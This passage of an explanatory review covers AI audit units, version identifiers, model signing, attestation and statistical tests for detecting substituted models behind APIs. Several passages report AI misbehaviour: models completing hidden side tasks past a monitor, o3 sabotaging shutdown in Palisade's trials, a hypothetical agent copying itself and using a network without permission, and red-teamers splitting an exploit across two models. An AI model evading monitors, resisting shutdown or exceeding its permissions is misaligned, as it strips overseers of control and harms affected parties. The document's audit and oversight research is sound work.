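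If the systems pass all three, the auditor records why, which evidence can be reused, how long the decision is valid and what would require another check. If they fail any of them, the auditor records where. Evidence that one system complies then does not cover the other, which may need a separate assessment.

European medical-device law already allows something like this. A manufacturer may use clinical data from another company's device if it shows that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically similar and has enough access to the other device's data. Ferrario finds such rules too vague for AI, partly because they apply to whole products rather than to an AI component inside one. He also points out that the European AI Act has no test of its own for whether two systems on the market are the same.

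### Small drifts and self-chosen profiles

If the levels must be exactly equal, almost no system would count as the same from one measurement to the next. Suppose a triage system's level is its accuracy, and its true accuracy stays at 94%. In samples of 1,000 patients, the measured figure would typically vary by about three-quarters of a percentage point by chance. Requiring the measured levels to be equal would therefore make it count as a different system even though nothing had changed.

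Ferrario deals with this by dividing the possible scores into a few bands, or "plateaus", such as high, medium and low. The level changes only when the system crosses from one band to another. If the high band starts at 90%, a fall from 94% to 93.9% doesn't change the level. Bands also make it possible to detect gradual decline, which can go unnoticed with a simple tolerance. A system that loses one point of accuracy every month stays within one point of the previous month's version, yet after ten months it has lost ten points. With bands, it eventually drops to a lower level.

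The boundaries also produce odd results. A system that falls from 99% to 90% remains the same system, but one that falls from 90.1% to 89.9% becomes a different one, and sampling error could easily cause the smaller fall. A system that drops a band for a week and then recovers is the same system before and after but a different one in between. One that improves enough to move up a band also becomes a different system. These results count against function+ as a theory of what a system is, but they matter less if an auditor uses the bands to decide when to test again.

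Combining several requirements into one level can also hide the change an auditor cares about. If the level is the average of an accuracy score and a fairness score, a system whose scores move from 95 and 85 to 99 and 81 stays at 90, but an earlier finding about its fairness would no longer hold. The auditor should check the specific property in the finding as well as the overall level.

The provider's influence over the profile is harder to fix. Ferrario accepts that the choice of metrics, weights and combining rule depends on the designer and the context. He wants providers to declare and justify these choices in a standard format, and suggests that public bodies adopt common metrics. The law also limits the choice by listing requirements for every high-risk system, but these are general. A provider could still draw wide bands to avoid a new assessment, or add a flattering index to justify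 a higher price. Disclosure would let an auditor see this but not overrule it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors be able to set their own metrics and criteria. This would address the problem more directly, especially if they set them before seeing the results.

General-purpose assistants raise a further difficulty because their intended function is so broad. Ferrario notes that a system whose core function is to generate text may in practice serve as a therapist or a reviewer of scientific papers. He asks providers to document such roles and any excluded uses. Without this documentation, nearly any two chatbots would pass D1.

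### When a single system is too small a unit

Trajectory Labs got a working exploit in four of its sessions with Fable 5.1, but only by also using a second, weaker model. The testers gave Fable harmless-looking pieces of the task, and the other model supplied the steps that made the result dangerous. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own. Even so, a finding about Fable alone does not cover what someone can do with Fable and another model together.

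Other risks arise inside the company. Anthropic measures how often its models complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without step-by-step reasoning and 13.9% with it. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% in both settings against an older monitor. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was when it came out. This result depends on both the model and the monitor, so replacing the monitor could change it even if the model stayed the same. Customers who see only the finished product cannot check the result.

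*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for auditing the whole organisation for this reason, and because a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public. Its authors want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about particular systems. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
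- AAL-2 gives the auditor more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the company. It is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 requires the auditor to take still less on trust and to examine more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

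The unit therefore grows with the level of assurance. An auditor who suspects a company of hiding something has to look beyond the system the company chose to present.

The parts of a company also change at different speeds. The paper recommends occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings and API behaviour. Auditors would state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

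An organisation-level audit cannot replace tests of individual systems. A company with careful procedures can still sell a biased hiring tool, so an employer who wants to use that tool needs a finding about the tool and their applicants. An organisation-level audit is most useful for claims about security, internal use and how the company makes decisions, which a product test can't check.

### Which unit can answer for harm

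Courts need a unit that can pay damages or change its behaviour, and AI agents make one hard to find. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. The FBI arrives three months later because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who was running the copy that approved the connection.

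Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit whose behaviour it is meant to change. They think the law needs both, since even a careful owner can't predict or supervise every decision an agent makes. Employers face a similar limit, and the law can punish an employee who commits a crime as well as an employer who was negligent.

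They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why agents should be counted by their goals. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will accept the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Copies of a model could resemble either pair.

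Identical weights do not settle which agent an audit is about. Copies may have different instructions and memories, and models from several companies may pursue one goal together. An agent may also continue while its owner gradually replaces its weights, prompt and memory. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that this was their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The evidence is thin, because a change in wording can affect a model's behaviour for other reasons. But what counts as the same agent matters in practice. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to reduce resistance to shutdown, and this can work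 only if preserving the weights preserves what the agent is trying to protect.

Arbel and colleagues propose creating the unit the law needs, an "algorithmic corporation" (A-corp) owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners' names would be on record. Each of its legal acts would need a secure digital certificate, which the owner would give to a managing AI. That AI could pass limited permissions to other agents. Any certified act would therefore be traceable to a human owner, which provides thin identity.

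Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managers would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. The expected result is that the surviving A-corps act as coherent agents and avoid causing harm, because damages would cost them resources.

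Some legal scholars reject the premise. Jack Balkin argues that the law only has to divide rights and duties among human beings, and Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Registering owners is the stronger part of the proposal because it doesn't depend on a theory of what AIs want. But it works only for agents that use a certificate, so it doesn't help a court deal with an agent that breaks into a network without one. Arbel and colleagues would require A-corps for access to things such as American markets and computing power. The argument about competition is an untested prediction, and an A-corp with perfectly coherent goals might still break the law if it expected to escape detection.

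An A-corp would also be the wrong unit for most technical findings. It would remain the same legal person after its managers had replaced every model inside it, as an ordinary company does when it replaces its staff. It would still be liable for earlier harm, but a refusal rate measured on the old models would no longer apply.

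## Recording which system was tested

To decide whether an old refusal rate still applies, an auditor must know exactly which system produced it. In the Grok case of December 2025, regulators could not distinguish the faulty version from the one xAI deployed as the remedy, and Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that this effectively broke the audit trail. To check a remedy, a regulator needs to send the same requests to both versions, which is impossible if both are labelled only "Grok".

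### What a record has to hold

A useful record lists the test conditions and every part of the system that could affect the finding. The table records the test in which Tarn refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests.

| Item | Entry for Tarn | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name and host | "Tarn", on the owner's own servers | Auditor |
| Weights | Hash of the checkpoint file, beginning 7c1e | Owner; the auditor recomputed it |
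| Architecture and code | Code revision 4b2d | Owner |
| Numerical precision | 16 bits per weight | Owner |
| System prompt | Version 12, full text and hash | Owner |
| Misuse filter | Rule file, version 31, and hash | Owner |
| Router | Version 5; 500 requests to each setting | Owner's logs |
| Tools | Web search and code runner, slow setting only; copies of all pages the search returned | Owner's logs |
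| Sampling settings | Temperature (randomness of word choice) 0.7; no fixed random seed | Owner |
| Serving software | Program, version and build settings | Owner |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips | Owner |
| Date and time | 14 September 2026, 09:00 to 11:30 UTC | Auditor |
| Region and account | France; a new free account with no stored memory | Auditor |
| The test | All requests and answers, and the rule for counting a refusal | Auditor |

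Some of these entries that seem administrative can change the result. Different chips and serving programs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally the model's next word. Region and account matter because providers often release a change to some users first, or apply different rules in different countries.

The last column shows how much the auditor has taken on trust. An auditor who could only use the public version of Tarn would have to leave most of the table blank or copy in what the owner said.

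A hash lets someone recognise a file later but not rebuild it, so the owner also has to keep the files. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that when a company retires a closed model, nobody can replicate the research on it any more. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with public weights, although its publisher may still update or withdraw the original. If the owner wants to keep its system prompt secret, it can give the auditor only the hash, then reveal the text if a dispute arises and use the hash to show that the text has not changed.

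Researchers' records are usually much shorter. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, list 23 model versions. For the models they ran themselves, they give the revision hash and the repository on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. For OpenAI's hosted models, they could give only the name and a date. The names of the three GPT-5.6 versions contain a code name but no date, so the researchers used the creation time from OpenAI's listing.

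### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define the goal of such a record as resolving an identifier, which means finding the system configuration it stands for. Formally, resolution is a function r: I → S ∪ {⊥}, where I is the set of identifiers, S is the set of system configurations and ⊥ means that the identifier matches no configuration.

An identifier has referential stability in a context C if everyone who uses it in that context reaches the same configuration. The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or some combination. If r(i; c) is the configuration that identifier i leads to on occasion c, then stable(r, i, C) holds when r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. In Git, a program that tracks versions of software, a commit hash always leads to the same files because Git computes it from their content. A branch name moves to the newest version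 by design. A tag is meant to keep pointing to the same version, but someone can move it.

A claim is bound if its identifier is stable wherever people want to use the claim, stable(r, i, C), and leads to something, r(i) ≠ ⊥. The second condition excludes retired models, whose names are formally stable because every request fails in the same way, but nobody can reach the system the claim was about.

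Suppose Tarn's owner tries out a new filter in Brazil. The name "Tarn" is then stable for users in France but not for all users, so the finding of 98% is bound for France and unbound for the whole service. An unbound claim may still be true. But if someone repeats the test and gets 95%, they may not be able to tell whether the first auditor made a mistake, the two used different methods, or the system changed. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o before its update in April 2025 faced this uncertainty. An auditor in that position has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or assume that any use of the service may involve an untested system.

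The definition leaves open how much configurations must differ before an identifier counts as unstable. Ristea and Mavroudis count the hardware as part of the configuration, but say that stability fails only when an identifier leads to "materially different" configurations. New chips could matter to someone trying to reproduce an answer word for word, but hardly matter to someone measuring a refusal rate to within one percentage point. Whether an identifier is stable therefore depends on the finding as well as on the three terms in the formula.

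### Dated names

Providers often offer two names for a model. An alias such as "gpt-4o" points to whatever version the provider currently recommends, while a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is supposed to always refer to the same version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in programming with language models, advises developers to use the dated name and record it with the other details of each run.

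In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine model developers on what they disclose after release. All nine offered versioned names, and five documented a name that users could pin to a fixed version. Only two published a central list of which version each alias pointed to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. Anthropic's identifiers have had no dates since the Claude 4.6 generation, but each refers to a single snapshot. None of the seven developers that also ran a consumer chatbot disclosed which snapshot it used.

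A fixed name is little use to an auditor if the published test results refer to something else. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API users request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not connect the names. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the released model, stating that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reached was the one in the report. One person did the scoring, so some of the counts are debatable, but Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples wherever every developer scored zero.

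An audit record should name the host as well as the model, because hosts can differ in how they run the same model and in what they disclose about it. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which also hosts it, does not.

### OpenAI's fingerprint field

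OpenAI's older API returns a short code, `system_fingerprint`, with each answer, which is a more detailed identifier than a dated name. According to OpenAI's documentation, the code identifies the configuration behind the answer, and developers should take a new code as a sign that the system has changed. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent batches of 100 identical requests to six model names. They fixed the random seed, set the temperature to zero, and used the same American account and internet address. This gave 11,600 readings per name and 69,600 in total.

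| Model name | Distinct codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

An auditor could not use a code recorded from this field to recognise the same system later, because even for the steadiest name, two readings picked at random would match less than 19% of the time. Occasional updates cannot explain the variety of codes. Each name had 116 batches, and four of the six produced more codes than that, so the code must sometimes have changed within a batch. Requests under one name were apparently going to many differently labelled set-ups at once.

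The study counted codes and did not compare answers, so it does not show that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI does not document exactly what produces a new code. It could be new weights, a software patch or a different group of servers. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the results undermine the assumption that a dated name leads to a consistent configuration. That follows if every detail of the servers counts as part of the configuration, but the results cannot show whether the differences affected any particular finding.

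The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no codes with any other name. An auditor might therefore use these codes to notice that a request had gone to the wrong snapshot, but not to confirm that the right one had stayed the same.

### Comparing the ways to identify a system

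Other methods rely less on the provider's word, but most of them need more of its cooperation. The table compares them with dated names.

| Method | What it fixes | Whom the auditor must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated name | The version the provider says it serves | The provider | Very little, until the provider retires the version |
| Content hash | Every byte of a file | Nobody, if the auditor can hash the file in use | Access to the file |
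| Signed manifest | A set of files and who signed them | The holder of the signing key | Managing keys; a new signature after every change |
| Attestation by secure hardware | The software and weights behind an answer | The chip maker, and the provider's initial set-up | Special hardware and engineering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Stated facts about a computation, such as the hash of the weights | The proof method and its software | Heavy computation; still at the research stage |
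| System and instance numbers | A system and one session with it | Whoever issues the numbers | Record-keeping and loss of privacy |

Outsiders can also compare a system's behaviour over time, which needs no cooperation but gives only statistical evidence.

### Hashes and signatures

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing a manifest, which is a list of files with the hash of each. The publisher lists the weights, settings and other files that belong together, then signs the whole list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files have not changed since the holder of the private key signed the list.

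NVIDIA signs every model in its public catalogue this way. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that checking the signature is separate from the checksum (a comparison of hashes) that NVIDIA's software runs automatically after a download. A checksum catches a damaged file, but an attacker who controls the download site could replace both the file and its checksum. The attacker would also need the private key to forge the signature.

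A signature protects only people who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have started signing models, but that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. Hashing and signing models also takes work. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), model files range from under a gigabyte to over a terabyte, and each fine-tuned or quantized copy needs a new hash and signature.

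Quantized copies are a particular problem because people usually run them on their own computers, and third parties often make them. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer's signature covers only the original weights. The third party can sign its copy, but this proves only who published it, and a copy with a hidden backdoor could also have a valid signature. To check that the copy came from the original, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare hashes.

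In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of files in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, type of processor and arithmetic settings used to make the file, partly because GGUF has no field for it. An outsider therefore couldn't reproduce any of them from the recorded information alone, though it might be possible with more information.

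They then tried to rebuild the files of four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. They also needed to know whether the compiler could merge a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds the result once instead of twice, and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. With these details, they reproduced seven of the eight target quantized files bit for bit on one common type of processor and five on another. An entry such as "4-bit version" in an audit record is therefore too vague to recover the file.

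The problem looks easy to fix. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform tested and worsened the model's score at predicting text by only 0.06%.

### Proof of what produced an answer

A hash of a stored file does not show that the file produced a particular answer, since a hosted service could keep one checkpoint on disk and run another. Attestation addresses this with a secure area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot alter. When the service starts, the hardware hashes the software and weights loaded there and issues a report that links a signing key to them. The service signs its answers with that key. An auditor can check the signature and the report without seeing the weights, and any change to the hashed software or weights produces a different report.

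Ristea and Mavroudis argue that this would also expose a provider that deliberately tuned a new version to pass the auditor's tests. The provider still has to set up the hardware honestly, and the method fails if the provider controls the entire attestation system. It also does not cover anything that runs outside the secure area. If Tarn's filter ran on an ordinary server, attesting the checkpoint would provide no evidence about 900 of the 980 refusals.

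With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider would instead prove mathematically that a computation used weights with a given hash, or stayed within declared settings, without revealing the weights. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, and neither is in routine use for this purpose. Sharif states that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. The statement appears in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft is Sharif's own proposal for such a system, not an adopted standard.

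### Numbers for systems and sessions

A record of the weights and filter may not be enough to investigate an AI agent, because the same system can behave differently in two sessions if its instructions differ. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an identifier with one number for the system and another for the instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. The identifier would link to information such as test results, past incidents and any other instances that the session had started. If an agent launched several others to make scam calls, for example, investigators could follow the links back to the original session.

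The system number would change when the provider replaced the underlying model or a user fine-tuned it. A reloaded conversation would keep its instance number. If a user asked for a second answer and continued both conversations, each branch would get its own instance number, with a link to their common origin. For Tarn's refusal rate, the system number would also have to change whenever an engineer edited the filter.

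An ID is useful only if people can trust it. Chan and colleagues consider attackers who alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge a new one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can counter these attacks, but they don't ensure that the information linked to an ID is correct. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. Long-lasting IDs could also let companies or governments track what people do with their AI assistants. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people.

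Since then, developers have widely adopted identifiers mostly for versions and files, such as fixed model names and signed manifests. These help an auditor establish which model someone used, but not which session caused a particular harm.

### Version numbers on Hugging Face

Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face under almost any name, and the site has no official version numbering. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, surveyed 108 of its users and analysed 14,296 model names. They found that the names, unlike those of ordinary software packages, often include the architecture, size or training data, but that developers often include different information from what users say they want. Some names are also misleading. Meta named a model "nllb" because of a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), whereas most developers choose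 a new name only when the architecture changes. The researchers' automatic tool could identify a model's type from its structure with over 90% accuracy, so software can catch some wrong labels.

Names are even less reliable as a guide to versions. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models and found a version number in the names of only 3,471 (6.64%). A sample of 384 names followed 148 different patterns. The repositories' histories contained 524,419 changes to weight files, and the names reflected almost none of them. Many of these changes may have been harmless, since a new file can implement the same function, but a user who recorded only the name could not tell whether they were.

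Even where version numbers exist, they are a poor guide to what changed. Ordinary software often uses semantic versioning. In a number such as 2.4.1, a change in the first digit means that the new version may break programs that rely on the old one, a change in the second means new features, and a change in the third means small repairs. Ajibode and colleagues found that on Hugging Face, moves from one whole number to the next involved more changes on average than smaller steps (31 against 10), but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. They suggest that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily.

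They recommend that model developers adopt something closer to semantic versioning. Deciding which updates count as compatible is difficult, because an update can raise a model's average score and still make it worse at the one task a customer needs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) discusses an earlier proposal to choose version numbers by comparing behaviour across a set of tasks. This could work for developers who control their own releases, but it does not help customers of a hosted model if the provider changes the model without changing its name.

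A single version number also cannot describe a product with many parts. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* gives the example of a product that searches documents using an index built with a model. If an engineer updates the model but not the index, the search may get worse without any error message. The paper calls for an equivalent of the "lockfile" in ordinary software, which lists the exact version of every component. For Tarn, this would be a machine-readable version of the audit record, covering everything from the weights to the filter rules. Customers cannot by themselves lock a model hosted by another company, so the paper proposes contracts that commit the provider to a cryptographically identified snapshot.

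## Checking that the model in service is the one that was tested

An auditor with a full record of the version of Tarn that passed the audit still cannot see what Tarn's servers are running today. Unless the provider offers attestation, the auditor has to send requests and judge from the replies whether they come from the version that was tested.

### What the auditor can see

Most commercial services return only text through their API. Some also return log probabilities, which show how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) was to come next. The auditor also needs reference answers to compare the replies with. If the developer has published the weights or given the auditor a copy, the auditor can run the model and generate as many reference answers as they want. Otherwise, the only reference is a set of answers that the auditor collected earlier from the same service. Those answers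 can reveal a change since then, but not whether the service was running the tested model when they were collected.

### An equality test step by step

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. A model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so the same weights can produce different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore compares distributions, meaning how often each possible answer comes up. Its null hypothesis is that the reference copy (P) and the service (Q) are equally likely to give any answer y to any test prompt x, written P(y | x) = Q(y | x). The auditor keeps this hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong.

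With Gao and colleagues' settings and invented results, a test runs as follows:

1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
2. The auditor sends each prompt ten times to the service and ten times to the reference copy, with the same settings, and keeps up to 50 tokens of each answer. This gives 250 answers from each source.
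3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which the tokens differ. Suppose two answers from the reference differ at 30 positions on average, two from the service also differ at 30, and one from each differ at 32.
4. The test statistic is twice the average between the sources minus the two averages within them, or 2 × 32 − 30 − 30 = 4. If both sources had the same distribution, it would be close to zero.
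5. To see how often chance alone would give 4 or more, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates the statistic, 1,000 times over. If 13 of the random splits reach 4, the p-value is 0.013.
6. The auditor compares the p-value with a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.05. Since 0.013 is lower, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and flags the service. With this threshold, about 5% of services that match the reference exactly would also fail.

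The statistic is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

A pass doesn't show that the two sources are the same, since no finite test can. How strong the evidence is depends on the test's power, its chance of flagging a service that differs. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4%, so the test would typically miss nearly a quarter of such changes. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the full-precision originals. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a model had trained once on each of 1,000 examples. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training a model for one purpose can detectably change its answers on unrelated subjects.

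In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one provider. They accepted either the full-precision or the 16-bit version of Meta's weights as genuine. Eleven endpoints failed: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

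These results are old and are weak evidence about the same providers now. They also don't show why an endpoint differed or whether its answers were worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two sources was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

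### Providers that recognise the test

A dishonest provider could recognise ten copies of the same Wikipedia fragment, since they don't look like normal customer requests, and send them to the genuine model while serving customers a cheaper one. As Zhu, Ye and colleagues recount in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Cai and others showed that providers can also escape detection by quantizing the model or by substituting another for a random subset of requests. Any check that relies on a provider's answers has this weakness, which attestation would avoid.

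Zhu and colleagues designed a test that is harder to spot. The auditor sends the service 100 prompts from real conversations, each only once. For each prompt, the reference copy generates 100 answers. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its tokens tend to fall. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 reference scores. The auditor flags the service if these ranks cluster, for example if too many of its answers rank among the least likely.

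The researchers simulated providers that substituted between 0% and 100% of their answers. Averaged over that range, the test detected 4-bit versions of three models 39% to 64% of the time, compared with 21% to 63% for the MMD test. It detected 8-bit versions of two of the models only about 5% of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate. Its average detection rate was much higher, 86% to 90%, for hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training.

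The two methods disagreed about one live service. The MMD test flagged the Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model in 21% of trials. An auditor who reported the original result as a model substitution would have mistaken a formatting error for a different model.

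The rank-based test requires the weights, so it works only for open models or models whose developer cooperates. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model just for the prompts that would otherwise produce unusual scores.

### Honest reasons for different answers

A service can run the tested weights and still give different answers, sometimes because of choices the provider made. The provider may raise the temperature, exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it.

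Other differences come from rounding, which depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down both times, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order depends partly on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, which changes with how busy the service is. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies batching as the most common source of these rounding differences. The choice of inference engine, the program that runs the network, can also affect results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) surveys 200 engines and treats this choice as an undocumented source of differences between evaluations.

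Tiny numerical differences can change a model's answer. *BlockLock* (2026) describes repeated runs of one prompt on the same model, with no other requests in the batch and the software always picking the highest-scoring token. At the 280th token, one candidate's score was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, so a different token overtook it and the rest of the text diverged. When the server padded requests to equal length and ran them in batches, only 52.59% of the compared pairs of outputs matched. Methods that fixed the order of computation raised this to 100%.

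An auditor can measure this noise by running the reference copy in several ways before testing the service. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) used 12 combinations of hardware and settings, and recorded how far into each answer the texts first differed.

Rounding noise is a serious problem when comparing answers word for word, but less so for equality tests. Zhu and colleagues compared each of three models across two types of chip, and neither test found a significant difference. Providers' choices cause more trouble because they change the distribution of answers. If a service uses a higher temperature than the reference, a sensitive test will flag it even though nobody has substituted another model.

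### When one request in ten goes to another model

Suppose an outside company hosts Tarn's checkpoint but secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who sends 200 requests will get about 20 answers from the cheaper model, usually between 12 and 28. A test that pools all 200 answers can easily miss them, because the MMD is a squared distance and is only 1% as large when 10% of the answers are substituted as when all of them are.

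Pooled results can also look the same for an honest provider and a dishonest one. Suppose the auditor scores how improbable each answer is under the reference model. Scores for genuine answers average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for substituted answers average 4. With 180 genuine and 20 substituted answers, the overall average is 0.4. An honest provider that uses a slightly higher temperature might raise all 200 scores by 0.4, which gives the same average.

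The auditor can tell the two providers apart from the individual scores. If the auditor subtracts 0.4 from every score, almost none of the honest provider's answers remain above 3, but about 15 of the 20 substituted answers in the dishonest provider's batch do.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that works this way. The auditor runs the reference model over each returned answer and calculates the surprisal s of each token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. The score of an answer is

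z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where H is the surprisal expected at that point in the text and σ² is its variance. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to summing to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3.

To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers with the reference model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and quantized weights. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that its batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the main tests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

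The null hypothesis is therefore broader than in the earlier tests. It is that the service runs the claimed model in one of several acceptable ways, so the auditor has to decide which ways to accept. Qwen's own developer applies a repetition penalty, so leaving such penalties out of the accepted ways raised the false-alarm rate for its endpoint to 26.9% in one setting.

The study used 143,955 responses from honest endpoints and six substitute models. The test flagged most of the 26 honest endpoints in less than 1% of simulated audits, and flagged one, the highest, in 6.9%. The researchers inferred that these endpoints were honest from the providers' documentation and a short check of their settings. To measure power, they mixed real answers from a substitute into answers they generated with the claimed model. The table shows how often the test detected 10% substitution in 200 requests. Short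 answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
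| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the claimed model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised power from 33% to 62% and from 69% to 93%. But with long answers from the developer's own platform, power never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. More requests evidently do not help if too few of the substitute's answers are unusual under the reference model.

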